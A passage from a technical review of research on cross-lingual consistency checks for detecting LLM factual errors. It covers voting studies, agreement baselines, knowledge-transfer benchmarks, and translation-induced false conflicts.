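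A majority vote doesn't need the right answer, and here the advantage of several languages mostly disappeared. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. The researchers paired each question with a right or wrong answer at random, so guessing would score about 50%:

| Dataset | Single verdict | Vote in one language | Vote across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
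| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0 | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Wino-X (translation) | 49.0 | 48.1 | 50.2 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2 | 56.1 | 57.1 |

The multilingual vote beat the one-language vote by one or two points on four datasets and lost by 10 and 17 points on the other two. Surprisingly, a vote among judges who are right 59% of the time did no better than a coin toss. Ties are one possible reason. The study's main method uses four languages, and if the vote also used four and counted ties as wrong, independent judges with 59% accuracy would score only about 46%. That still wouldn't explain the whole drop on Wino-X.

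The main method shows the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asks it to reconsider. This raised accuracy on XCOPA from 58.6% to 63.4%, compared with 60.7% when the judge reconsidered in one language. The judge changed 5.7% of its verdicts when the languages mostly agreed and about 18% when they agreed less. If the study's rates are shares of all the verdicts in each group, corrections made up about half of the changes when the languages mostly agreed and between two thirds and three quarters when they agreed less. So conflicts helped identify verdicts worth reconsidering. However, the study didn't run the same analysis on conflicts between repeated samples in one language, which might have been just as useful.

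The choice of languages barely affected this method's accuracy, which was 62.0% with languages from one family and 62.1% with languages from different families. This is some evidence against the idea that distant languages work better, though it comes from judging rather than recall.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, ran a clearer equal-budget comparison. They used GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, in 17 languages including English. For each question, they compared four answers to the English question, four answers to English paraphrases, and one answer in each of four languages. The table gives the average results over random sets of four, in per cent:

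| Model | Measure | Repeated English | Rephrased English | Four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | At least one right | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Majority vote | 53.6 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | At least one right | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Majority vote | 49.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | At least one right | 74.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Majority vote | 62.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

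Using four languages always gave the best chance of at least one right answer. But each GPQA question has four options, so four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time, more often than four English samples from Qwen2.5-72B or Llama 3.1 70B did. Diskind and colleagues warn that noise can inflate their upper bounds in the same way.

In the majority vote, using four languages scored 1 to 3 points lower than repeated English for all three models. Gao and colleagues explain that the extra right answers come from only a few languages, often on questions that the models get wrong in most languages. A lone right answer loses the vote, and adding languages can add more wrong answers. A disagreement detector would flag such a question, so poor voting results don't rule out useful detection. It would also flag questions that a model got wrong only in one language it handles poorly.

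Asking the model to choose between the conflicting answers didn't reliably solve the problem. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers, it chose the English one 42% of the time when that answer was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong. For Thai, the figures were 7% and 6%. The choice seems to have depended far more on the language than on whether the answer was correct. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was better at choosing right answers, and it was the only model for which choosing this way worked better with several languages than with English alone.

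### Votes on mathematics problems

The results are more favourable in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer by several routes. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma2-9B on MGSM. A majority vote over 11 answers, each in a different language, was right on 90.8% of questions, compared with 88.0% for a vote over ten English answers. The two votes used almost the same number of answers, but the difference in accuracy amounts to only seven questions out of 250.

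Accuracy peaked at 92.0% with 24 answers and was 91.6% with 110, which suggests that some languages lowered the result. When Yu and colleagues tried every combination of languages, the best had six and averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.3% for all 11 and 90.8% for English and Russian alone. They chose that combination using the same 250 questions they scored it on, and its lead over the full set was about two questions, so a different combination might do best on another test.

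The paper's larger claimed gains come from less evenly matched comparisons. The 18.5-point gain is over a vote in Telugu, the model's weakest language in the test. The 4.1-point gain over English compares votes over more than 20 answers with votes over ten English answers. Answer extraction also had a large effect on scores. In another MGSM experiment, which used a different extraction program, the ten-sample English vote scored 71.6% instead of 88.0%. A program that works slightly better in some languages than in others could easily change a gap of three points.

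Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer test on CMATH, a set of Chinese mathematics problems. They compared ten answers split between Chinese and English with ten answers in one language. The mixed vote beat a vote in the model's stronger language by 1.0 point for DeepSeek-Math-7B, 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 for Gemma2-9B. These gains are small, but a mixed vote doesn't require the developer to know which language is stronger. DeepSeek-Math did better in Chinese, while Qwen2.5-Math did better in English, even though the problems were originally Chinese.

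Lai and colleagues compared a vote among answers sampled only in English with a vote among the same number of answers divided among eight languages, using a range of sample sizes. The multilingual vote was slightly worse than the English one with Llama 3.1, but better with Qwen2.5 when there were 16 or more answers. The researchers left out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu because accuracy in those languages was very low, so the comparison somewhat favours the multilingual vote.

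Rephrasing the prompt in English was often a better use of model calls than asking in several languages. On MGSM, a vote over five English versions of the prompt beat a vote over eight languages for 10 of 12 models, tied for one and lost for one. On MATH500, a harder set, rephrasing did better for seven of the 12. Combining rephrasings and languages often did better than either alone, but it also used more answers.

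In the same study, models that gave more consistent answers across English phrasings tended to be more accurate, while consistency across languages was only weakly related to accuracy. A model can be excellent at mathematics in English but poor at reading Telugu, which would weaken the relation. This comparison between models doesn't settle whether disagreement works as a detector, because a detector has to separate right answers from wrong ones within a single model.

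### The within-language ceiling

A model often gives different answers to the same question even in one language. If its English answers match each other 80% of the time, its English and Portuguese answers could also match 80% of the time even if language had no effect. Agreement between languages therefore means little until researchers divide it by the model's agreement within a single language.

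Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, made this correction for eight models across 41 languages. They compared actions rather than answers. Each model planned a task with five tools, including search, calculation and translation, and the researchers recorded the order in which it called them. They ran every task twice in each language, changing only the random seed. The corrected score, which they call retention, is

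retention = agreement across languages / agreement within one language

At a temperature of 0.5, Gemma 3 27B had an agreement of 0.80 with itself and 0.67 across languages, a ratio of about 0.84. Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, had 0.63 and 0.59, a ratio of about 0.93. The paper reports ratios of 0.83 and 0.92 because it gives more weight to tests with more language pairs. Gemma's agreement across languages is higher, but Sarvam-M's drops by a smaller proportion when the language changes. This is only because Sarvam-M's agreement with itself was so low to begin with.

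At temperature 0, self-agreement rose to 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Sarvam-M, while Gemma's agreement across languages barely changed. Retention at this temperature was 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Sarvam-M. A corrected figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

Voting over five runs had a similar effect. It raised self-agreement by 0.078 for Gemma and 0.071 for Sarvam-M, but agreement across languages by only 0.052 and 0.053. Retention fell by 0.01 to 0.02 for each model. Voting removes much of the random variation, but not the systematic differences between languages. A detector could therefore take a vote in each language first and compare only the winning answers. Fewer of the remaining conflicts would come from chance, although they still wouldn't necessarily indicate errors.

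Here is the correction applied to the invented case of 1,000 questions. Two English answers agree 80% of the time, two Portuguese answers agree 70% of the time, and an English answer agrees with a Portuguese one 60% of the time. The ceiling is the average of the two self-agreements:

ceiling = (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75

retention = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

Sampling accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points of raw disagreement, and only the remaining 15 come from the change of language. Roughly 250 of the 400 conflicts in the Portuguese check would have occurred even if the model's answer probabilities had been the same in both languages.

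The correction also separates random variation from a real effect of language. If a model's answers about the bridge are split 60–40 between 1931 and 1947 in both languages, retention is 1 and a Portuguese answer is no more informative than another English sample. Retention is 0 if the model always answers 1931 in English and 1947 in Portuguese, and the conflict then appears only when the question is asked in both languages.

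Some answers also match by chance. In the study of tool use, call sequences from two unrelated tasks had an average similarity of 0.56, because there were only five tools and many sequences were short. If c is this chance level, the corrected agreement is

(observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

After this correction, the four largest models that followed the required format kept only 15–18% of their self-agreement at temperature 0, instead of 71–73%. For factual questions, the correction is essential for yes-or-no answers but matters much less for dates or names.

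### What carries over to factual recall

Most of these experiments test reasoning, judging or tool use. The gains from voting on mathematics problems may not carry over to closed-book questions. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake in English can redo the calculation in German, but it can't work out when a bridge opened if it never learned the date. The equal-budget control and the within-language ceiling still apply to closed-book questions, because neither depends on the type of task.

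*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the right measurement for facts. The researchers sampled ten open-ended answers at each of two temperatures from four models, converted the answers to English, and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. They found the models' factual answers unstable across languages. But two sets of ten English answers would also differ by chance, so this method needs a same-language baseline too.

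None of these studies compared the AUROC from ten English samples with the AUROC from a mix of five English samples and five in another language, on the same closed-book questions. That comparison would settle the question for detection. Also testing ten English rephrasings would show whether the language matters or only the change of wording.

The best evidence that a second language can add factual information comes from Diskind and colleagues, who measured accuracy rather than hallucination detection. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 7 points on CLIKE, whose facts Wikipedia covers in all the tested languages, and by 6 points on ECLeKTic, whose facts come from articles that exist in only one of those languages. With the same compute, a prompt that asked the model to consider where the fact came from and then choose a language raised accuracy by 16 points on CLIKE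 and 15 on ECLeKTic.

Reasoning about a fact's origin may itself help a model recall it, so the change of language may not explain the whole gain. But working through English without that hint also gave larger gains than reasoning in the question's language (12 and 9 points). These gains are much larger than those from the multilingual votes on mathematics problems.

Asking the question in a second language helps a detector only if the model can answer it correctly in that language. If the model can answer correctly only in the source language, the disagreement between the two answers is a false alarm.

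## Facts a model can recall in one language but not in another

False alarms of this kind can be very common. *CCFQA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o mini the same factual questions in eight languages, leaving out ambiguous questions and ones whose answers vary between cultures. An automatic judge marked 82% of the model's English answers right but only 55% of its Korean ones. By the bound on false alarms, a detector that checked the English answers against the Korean ones would flag at least a third of the right English answers, and at most 40% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

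A gap like this may arise because the model cannot recall some facts in Korean at all, as most researchers have assumed. Piratla and colleagues argue instead that the model favours the right answer in both languages but is less sure of it in Korean, so a single Korean answer is often wrong. The difference matters for detection, because asking several times in Korean would solve the problem only if Piratla and colleagues are right.

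### Facts published in only one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article in the German Wikipedia but in none of the other 11. Human annotators checked the 384 questions and their translations. The test relies on the assumption that a model's training text covers each fact well in its source language and hardly at all in the others.

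The transfer score measures how often a model that answers a question correctly in the source language also answers it correctly in a target language. Subtracting this score from 100% gives the false-alarm rate of a detector that compares one answer in each language. GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65%, while four small open models scored between 17% and 40%. These averages appear to include each question's own source language, where the score is 100% by definition. Excluding the source language would lower the top two scores to about 64% and 62%, so the detector would flag more than a third of those models' correct answers.

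The score depended heavily on the pair of languages. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, it was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, though the test has only 16 German questions. Facts carried over well between languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Japanese facts carried over better to Chinese than to most other languages. The score also depended on direction, with Hindi facts carrying over to other languages 79% of the time but facts from other languages carrying over to Hindi only 60% of the time. This may be because Indian topics often appear in English-language newspapers even when the English Wikipedia has no article about them.

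Transfer rates vary with the questions. On questions about music, films and sport, *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports a transfer score of 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 57% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 24% and 17% on ECLeKTic. The two benchmarks may calculate the score differently, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) tested 14 open models on about 800 questions in 13 languages. Each question asked which country a person, city, landmark or festival belongs to. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. Every model made more errors in other languages than in the country's own language. The error rate was 2.4% in the country's own language and 9.9% in others for Llama 3 70B, and 10% and 46% for Gemma 2 2B. A detector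 that flagged answers in the country's own language when they disagreed with answers in other languages would flag at least 8% of Llama's right answers and 40% of Gemma's. For either model, at most 24% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

The design probably exaggerates how much the models recall in the country's own language. A model that had never come across Al Shashai might guess Saudi Arabia just because the question was in Arabic, and the guess would count as correct. In another test, Mistral 7B did not accept that someone called Li Wei lived in Russia, on the grounds that the name is Chinese, so guesses based on such associations seem likely. Counting how often a model answers "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic for people from elsewhere would help separate guessing from recall.

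### Recall fails more often than reading

Models usually understand the question in the target language well enough. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help with the ECLeKTic questions. Its transfer score was 62% without help, 64% with a suggestion to use knowledge from other languages, 70% when the prompt named the source language, and 76% when it also gave the title of the Wikipedia article. With the relevant text in the source language included, the score was 96%. The model could read a fact in one language and report it in another, so most of its failures must have been failures to recall the fact.

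In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer models. They gave the models an English Wikipedia article and an article on the same subject in another language, then asked in both languages about facts that appeared only in the second article and were more recent than the models' training data. Five larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well in both languages, but three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when asked in English. Part of the problem for small models may therefore be reading the supplied text.

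When the two articles contradicted each other, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. A system that searches the web before answering could therefore give conflicting answers in two languages without inventing anything.

The simplest reason a model might recall a fact in only one language is that the fact appeared more often in its training data in that language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) could check this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* because the training data of the open model OLMo-7B is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The probability of a right answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93. In Russian, the model recalled facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents almost perfectly.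 It also recalled a limited number of rare facts, mostly ones that were common in English, and mainly for questions about names.

In the same experiment, if OLMo recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. Checking Greek answers against English ones would therefore rarely flag a correct answer, but checking English answers against Greek ones would flag many. This applies to widely known facts and to a model trained mostly on English. For the dubbing artist on the German Wikipedia, German is probably the safer language to check against.

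Researchers still disagree about how far knowledge can cross between languages. In a controlled test reported in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers trained an English model further on Persian text. In the strictest version, they removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and found very little transfer from English. Large commercial models seem to do better. Piratla and colleagues mention a question from the Hindi Wikipedia about which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. A model answered it correctly in almost every language, although the name Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

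### Where recall breaks down inside a model

The logit lens converts a model's internal state after each layer into the words the model would output if it stopped there. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it to follow answers through two old models, LLaMA2-7B and the much smaller BLOOM-560M. They took their questions from KLAR, a dataset they built of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. It covers 20 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's field of work, and leaves out any relation that allows several right answers.

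Recall in LLaMA2, which has 32 layers, went through three stages. The model first processed the relation, such as that the question asks for a capital. From about layer 12, the right answer rose in the ranking of possible next words, both in English and in the question's language. At around layer 28, the English word began to drop and the word in the question's language rose above it. In the middle layers, the internal states for the same question in two languages were very similar (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction), even for pairs as different as English and Arabic. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact in a representation shared across languages and puts it into the question's language only at the end.

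The last stage can go wrong, as it did when LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" was the model's leading candidate in the middle layers, but it output the Chinese name for Toronto. The average over many errors showed the same pattern, with the right answer rising in the middle layers and a wrong one overtaking it near the end. However, Wang and colleagues chose errors on questions that the model answered correctly in English, so their analysis shows where recall fails in those cases but not what share of all errors such cases make up.

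Their attempted repair gives a rough idea of how many errors start in the last layers. They replaced those layers with a simple linear function, fitted to questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, so the repair removed only about 15% of each model's wrong answers. The linear function may be too crude to fix every late error, but many errors probably start earlier.

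In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on ten relations in five languages other than English and counted two kinds of failure. The model answered only 21% of the questions correctly. In 22% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first by about layer 21, but the model did not convert it into the right word in the target language. In the other 78%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

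That 78% combines two kinds of cases that a detector needs to separate. In some, the model could presumably recall the fact when asked in English, so a conflict between its answers would be a false alarm. In others, it probably hadn't learned the fact in any language, so a conflict would correctly expose a guess. The logit lens could also miss an answer that the model represents as something other than a single English word.

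Lu and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the model's internal state. For the late failure, they calculated the average difference between the model's state when translating a word and its state when recalling a fact, and added it at layer 21. The share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly into the target language rose from 40% to 68%. For the early failure, they added an average state taken from prompts with five worked examples, which made the model more likely to find the English answer. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. The model evidently held many facts that it failed to produce in the target language. But these results come from one small model, and putting the five examples directly in the prompt worked better than the early intervention.

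*PolyFact* (2026) reports a more recent case of the late failure, in which a model retrieved "London" but didn't produce the Spanish "Londres". Training the model to answer consistently across languages made such failures less common. If developers adopt such training, false alarms should become rarer, but errors might also become more alike across languages and so harder to detect.

### The same favourite answer with a wider spread

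Random variation can make a model look as if it knows a fact in only one language. Suppose a model has the same chance of answering a given question correctly in two languages, and that chance is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. It's right half the time in each language and right in both a third of the time, so its transfer score is only 67%, about what the best models scored on ECLeKTic. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the transfer score, which rises when a model becomes more reliable in the source language even if it transfers knowledge no better than before.

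Piratla and colleagues separate the two explanations with a simple mathematical model. Each possible answer k has a score z_k, and its probability is

P(k) = exp(α z_k) / Σ exp(α z_j)

The factor α sets how concentrated the answers are. A high α means that the model nearly always gives its favourite, and a low α means that its answers vary widely. The target language can differ from the source language in two ways:

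- With an unbiased error, the scores are the same in both languages but α is lower in the target language. Both languages favour the same answer, with more spread in the target language.
- With a biased error, the two languages favour different answers.

"Unbiased" means only that the model's top answer is the same in each language. If that answer is wrong, comparing the languages won't reveal the error.

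Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992), collecting 100 answers in each of several languages. The answers in languages other than Hindi varied a lot, but their average was close to the Hindi answer. The model seems to recall the same fact more weakly in those languages. If it recognised the name only in Hindi, its other answers should be guesses unrelated to 1992.

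According to their first two propositions, as the answers become less random, the chance of a match falls towards zero if the error is biased (Proposition 1) and rises if it is unbiased (Proposition 2). Suppose that a model asked about the imaginary bridge in English answers 1931 with a probability of 90% and 1947 with a probability of 10%. If the probabilities are 70% and 30% in Portuguese, the two answers match 66% of the time, and doubling α in both languages raises this to 84%. If Portuguese instead favours 1947 by 70% to 30%, the answers match 34% of the time, and doubling α lowers this to 16%.

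Proposition 3 links confidence in the two languages when the error is unbiased. Here confidence means the probability of the favourite answer. Let c be the confidence in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and γ the ratio of the target language's α to the source language's, with γ between 0 and 1. Then

target confidence ≥ 1 / [1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c)/c)^γ]

The minimum approaches 1 as c does. If the model recalls a fact with certainty in the source language, it should therefore also recall it in the target language, even if it is much weaker in that language.

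### Tests on five models

The first two propositions suggest testing whether the languages converge when the answers are less random. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces randomness, but it also shifted the answers themselves. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time, while its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7. (Rowen answers its rephrased questions at temperature 0, so its comparisons could have the same problem.) Piratla and colleagues instead combined up to ten answers per question at the default temperature.

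The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1 on ECLeKTic and on a version of the multiple-choice test MMLU in which the answer options are in a random mixture of languages. On both datasets, the distance between source and target answers shrank as the researchers combined more answers. They estimated that the error was unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the mixed-language MMLU questions.

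Averaging removes noise whether or not the languages favour the same answer, so the distance should fall at first under either explanation. The remaining distance is better evidence, but it depends on how the researchers measured it.

For ECLeKTic, the researchers used another model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the embeddings of the source answers, then did the same for the answers in all 11 target languages together. A question counted as unbiased if the two averages were about as close as those of correct answers normally are. Because the languages were pooled, a model could consistently give a wrong answer in Hebrew but the right one in the other ten languages, and the average would barely move. The 90% is a share of questions, so the share of unbiased language pairs could be lower. An average can also be close to the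 right answer when the most common answer is not, for example if the right answer is 1992 and the guesses are scattered evenly around it.

The 95% figure is also generous because, when the favourites differed, the researchers counted only the difference in probability that the two languages gave to the source favourite. If the source language favoured A over B by 60% to 40% and the target language favoured B by the same margin, the question counted as 0.2 of a mismatch. This keeps small differences in ten samples from counting too much, but the result would still be 95% if a quarter of the questions had different favourites with that margin. Choosing among four visible options is also much easier than recalling a name or date.

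A cleaner test used the 18% of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, whose answers a program can compare exactly. After the answers were combined, the accuracy gap between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. This is good support for the variance explanation, although a test on so few questions could miss a modest difference.

The researchers also added translations of the question to the prompt. With five translations, the share of cases in which both answers were right rose by between 3.5 and 12 percentage points. They see this as further evidence of unbiased error, but extra translations could also help a model recognise a name it had missed, which would correct a biased error. When they asked in Indonesian about facts from Hebrew sources, or the reverse, the translations lowered the share for four of six models. The sample was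 small, but this result doesn't fit the simple explanation that more versions of the question reduce noise.

Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages that are well represented in training. ECLeKTic doesn't include languages like Yoruba or Telugu, which a model may never have learned well enough to produce the right answer. The Persian experiment and the studies of small models don't necessarily contradict their conclusion. Large models may mostly share knowledge across languages, with extra noise in their answers, while small models and poorly covered languages have real gaps. An internal failure could also look like noise, for example if a model retrieves "Ottawa" internally but then outputs different Chinese city names on different attempts. Piratla and colleagues don't claim to know why answers vary more in the target language.

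As a partial check, Bajpai and colleagues, including Piratla, sampled ten answers per question in each language and fitted a straight line through zero to predict the success rate in the target language from the rate in the source language. A slope of 1 would mean that the models do equally well in both languages. For the open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, the slope on ECLeKTic was about 0.82. If the line is accurate at its upper end, these models fail about 18% of the time in the target language on facts they always get right in the source language. Under Proposition 3, such failures should be rare, so they would suggest some biased error. But the straight-line fit may itself have lowered the prediction for the best-known facts.

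Results on searching for facts through other languages also suggest that a model can access a fact from more than one language, but more easily from some than from others. On ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues measured 51.0% accuracy when they told the model to reason in the fact's source language, and 53.1% when the model considered the fact's origin and chose a language itself. If each fact were accessible only in its source language, the first instruction should have worked best.

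### How often single answers raise false alarms

Piratla and colleagues report enough data on five models to calculate how a detector that compares single answers would have done on ECLeKTic. They give the share of source-language answers that were right and the share of cases in which both the source and target answers were right. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of right source answers that were also right in the target language. The detector would flag the rest. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes that wrong answers never match across languages.

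| Model | Source answer right | Both answers right | Right source answers flagged | Precision, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 40.2% | 33% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 51.3% | 24% | 66% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 29.0% | 28% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 50.9% | 21% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 23.7% | 47% | 73% |

GPT-5 was right 58.6% of the time in the target languages, so the bound based on accuracy alone implies that at least 9% of its correct source-language answers would be falsely flagged. The actual figure is 21% because GPT-5 answered some questions correctly only in the target language.

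The flags would still have been useful. About 35% of GPT-5's source answers were wrong, while as many as 72% of the flagged ones could have been. But these questions are obscure and the models often get them wrong, so precision would be lower on easier ones.

### An example where both languages favour the right answer

Proposition 3 shows how bad a single comparison can be even when there is no knowledge gap at all. Suppose that a question has ten possible answers, that γ is 0.5, and that the model gives the right answer 90% of the time in the source language. The minimum confidence in the target language is

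1 / [1 + 9^0.5 × (0.1/0.9)^0.5] = 1 / (1 + 3 × 1/3) = 0.5

The minimum applies when the nine wrong answers are equally likely. Each then has a probability of about 1.1% in the source language and 5.6% in the target language. The chance that one answer from each language matches is

0.9 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.011 × 0.056 ≈ 0.46

The answers conflict 54% of the time, although both languages favour the same, correct answer.

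A majority vote in each language removes most of these conflicts. With ten answers per language and ties broken at random, the right answer wins almost every time in the source language and about 93% of the time in the target language. The two votes therefore agree about 93% of the time, compared with 46% for single answers. With 20 answers per language, they agree more than 99% of the time. If the languages had favoured different answers, voting would have made disagreement more likely.

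The same example shows how much a second language adds. Say the user has received one source answer, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. The detector can compare it with any of the following:

| Compared with | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target answer | 50% | 94% | 17% |
| One more source answer | 10% | 99% | 52% |
| Vote over ten target answers | 7% | 99% | 62% |
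| Vote over ten source answers | almost none | almost all | almost 100% |

If a single answer in the target language conflicts with the source answer, the chance of an error rises only from 10% to 17%. One more answer in the source language is much better evidence and takes the same number of model calls. Even ten target answers are barely better than one extra source answer. When the error is unbiased, target answers reflect the same preferences with more noise, so a detector works better if it uses its model calls on the source language.

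If the answer a model gives most often in both languages is wrong, voting doesn't help in either. A second language can help only if the model's most frequent answer in it is different, which is the biased case that Piratla and colleagues believe to be rare.

### Confidence in the source language

Piratla and colleagues used the year questions and the mixed-language MMLU to test whether a model's answers agree more across languages when it is more confident in its source answers. They measured confidence as the share of ten source answers that matched the most common one, and agreement by comparing the majority votes in the two languages. Agreement rose with confidence on both datasets, and the gap between languages almost disappeared for the most confident answers.

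This pattern supports using disagreement as a signal if the answers the model is unsure of are more often wrong, but it doesn't prove that the remaining conflicts are just noise. The OLMo experiment found that facts that appear often in training text are easier to recall in any language, so confidence and agreement could both rise because a fact is well known. ECLeKTic uses facts from one language's Wikipedia to avoid this problem, but a fact that a model recalls with great confidence may well appear in other languages elsewhere on the web.

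It also means that a detector could directly measure some of the uncertainty that a second language reveals. A system could first compare the source answer with a single target answer, which takes little compute, and sample several more source answers if the two conflict. If the source answers vary, the model was probably guessing. If they agree, the system could sample several target answers too. Variation among those suggests that the model is weaker in the target language, which makes the conflict a poor reason to withhold the source answer.

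If the model consistently gives one answer in the source language and a different one in the target language, more sampling won't settle the conflict. If the question is about something local, such as a Slovak village festival, the answer in the language of that place is more likely to be right. Otherwise, a web search is a good next step.

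## Translation errors, proper names and questions whose answer depends on the language

A model can give a steady answer in each of two languages, and the answers can conflict, even though it knows the fact in both. The cause may lie in the steps around the model. A cross-lingual check translates the question, including any names in it, and collects an answer. It often translates that answer back, and then has a judge, usually a language model, decide whether the two answers match. Each step can produce a false conflict, as these invented cases show:

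| Step | First language | Second language | Why the answers seem to conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the question | When did the bridge open? 1931 | When did builders complete the bridge? 1930 | The translator replaced "open" with "complete" |
| Rendering a name | A question about the film *Low Tide*: 1987 | The same question with a literal translation of the title: 1994 | The film has another title in the second language, and the literal one belongs to a different film |
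| Generating the answer (units) | 1,500 feet | 460 metres | The second answer uses another unit and rounds the figure |
| Generating the answer (detail) | Gdańsk | Poland | The second answer is correct but less specific |
| Translating the answer | One trillion | *Un billón*, translated as "one billion" | *Billón* means a million million in Spanish |
| Judging the match (dates) | 1931 | Shōwa 6 | The judge doesn't convert the Japanese era year |

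### Errors in the translated question

Even human translators sometimes change the meaning of questions. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined why models could solve some problems from the human-translated mathematics set MGSM in one language but not in another. Translation errors caused a significant portion of the wrong answers. One translation turned Tuesday into Thursday. In another problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that, but the German version discounts every glass after the first. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that solves both versions correctly appears to contradict itself.

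The same thing happens with closed-book questions. Piratla and colleagues found translation errors when they checked a few questions on which a model still favoured different answers in different languages after they had combined ten samples. The Chinese version of one question changed the name of the Rock Basement festival to "Rock Cellar", and restoring the original name confirmed that the translation had caused the wrong answer. Some of the roughly 10% of questions that they classed as biased may therefore reflect translation errors rather than differences in what the model recalls. They only made spot checks, so the share is unknown.

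Researchers disagree about how much damage translation does overall. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, linked translation errors to drops in accuracy, even after allowing for flaws in the English original and whether the model could answer it. On *MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human ones. But on *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tests reading and mathematics in 43 languages, two models did no worse on machine-translated questions. One possible reason is that a reading passage or mathematics problem supplies more context than a short factual question, which can depend on a single name or verb.

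How a test was translated may matter as well. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared the accuracy of 25 models in English and other languages. Accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than in English on human translations and 5.3 points lower on machine translations supplied with the datasets, but only 0.6 points lower on translations the researchers made with a language model. These groups cover different tasks and languages, but the pattern also held within single datasets. On PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 8.7 points in the four languages with human translations and by at most 1.5 points in the nine languages the researchers added, which included Swahili and Thai. The researchers suggest that a language model's translations are easier for other models to read because they stay close to the English wording.

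That helps a detector like Rowen, in which the model translates its own questions. But tests that use such translations may understate how often a detector raises false alarms on questions that Swahili speakers write themselves.

Strong models seldom misread a well-worded question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) classified errors on regional questions that people had written directly in the test language. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the errors came from missing knowledge rather than misunderstanding the question.

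### Names in another script

Names can cause errors even when the rest of the translation is fine. Suppose a question about the birth year of a little-known Welsh poet is translated from English into Chinese. The poet's name has no established Chinese spelling, so the translator picks characters that sound similar. The model may not connect them with the poet, and may guess a year instead.

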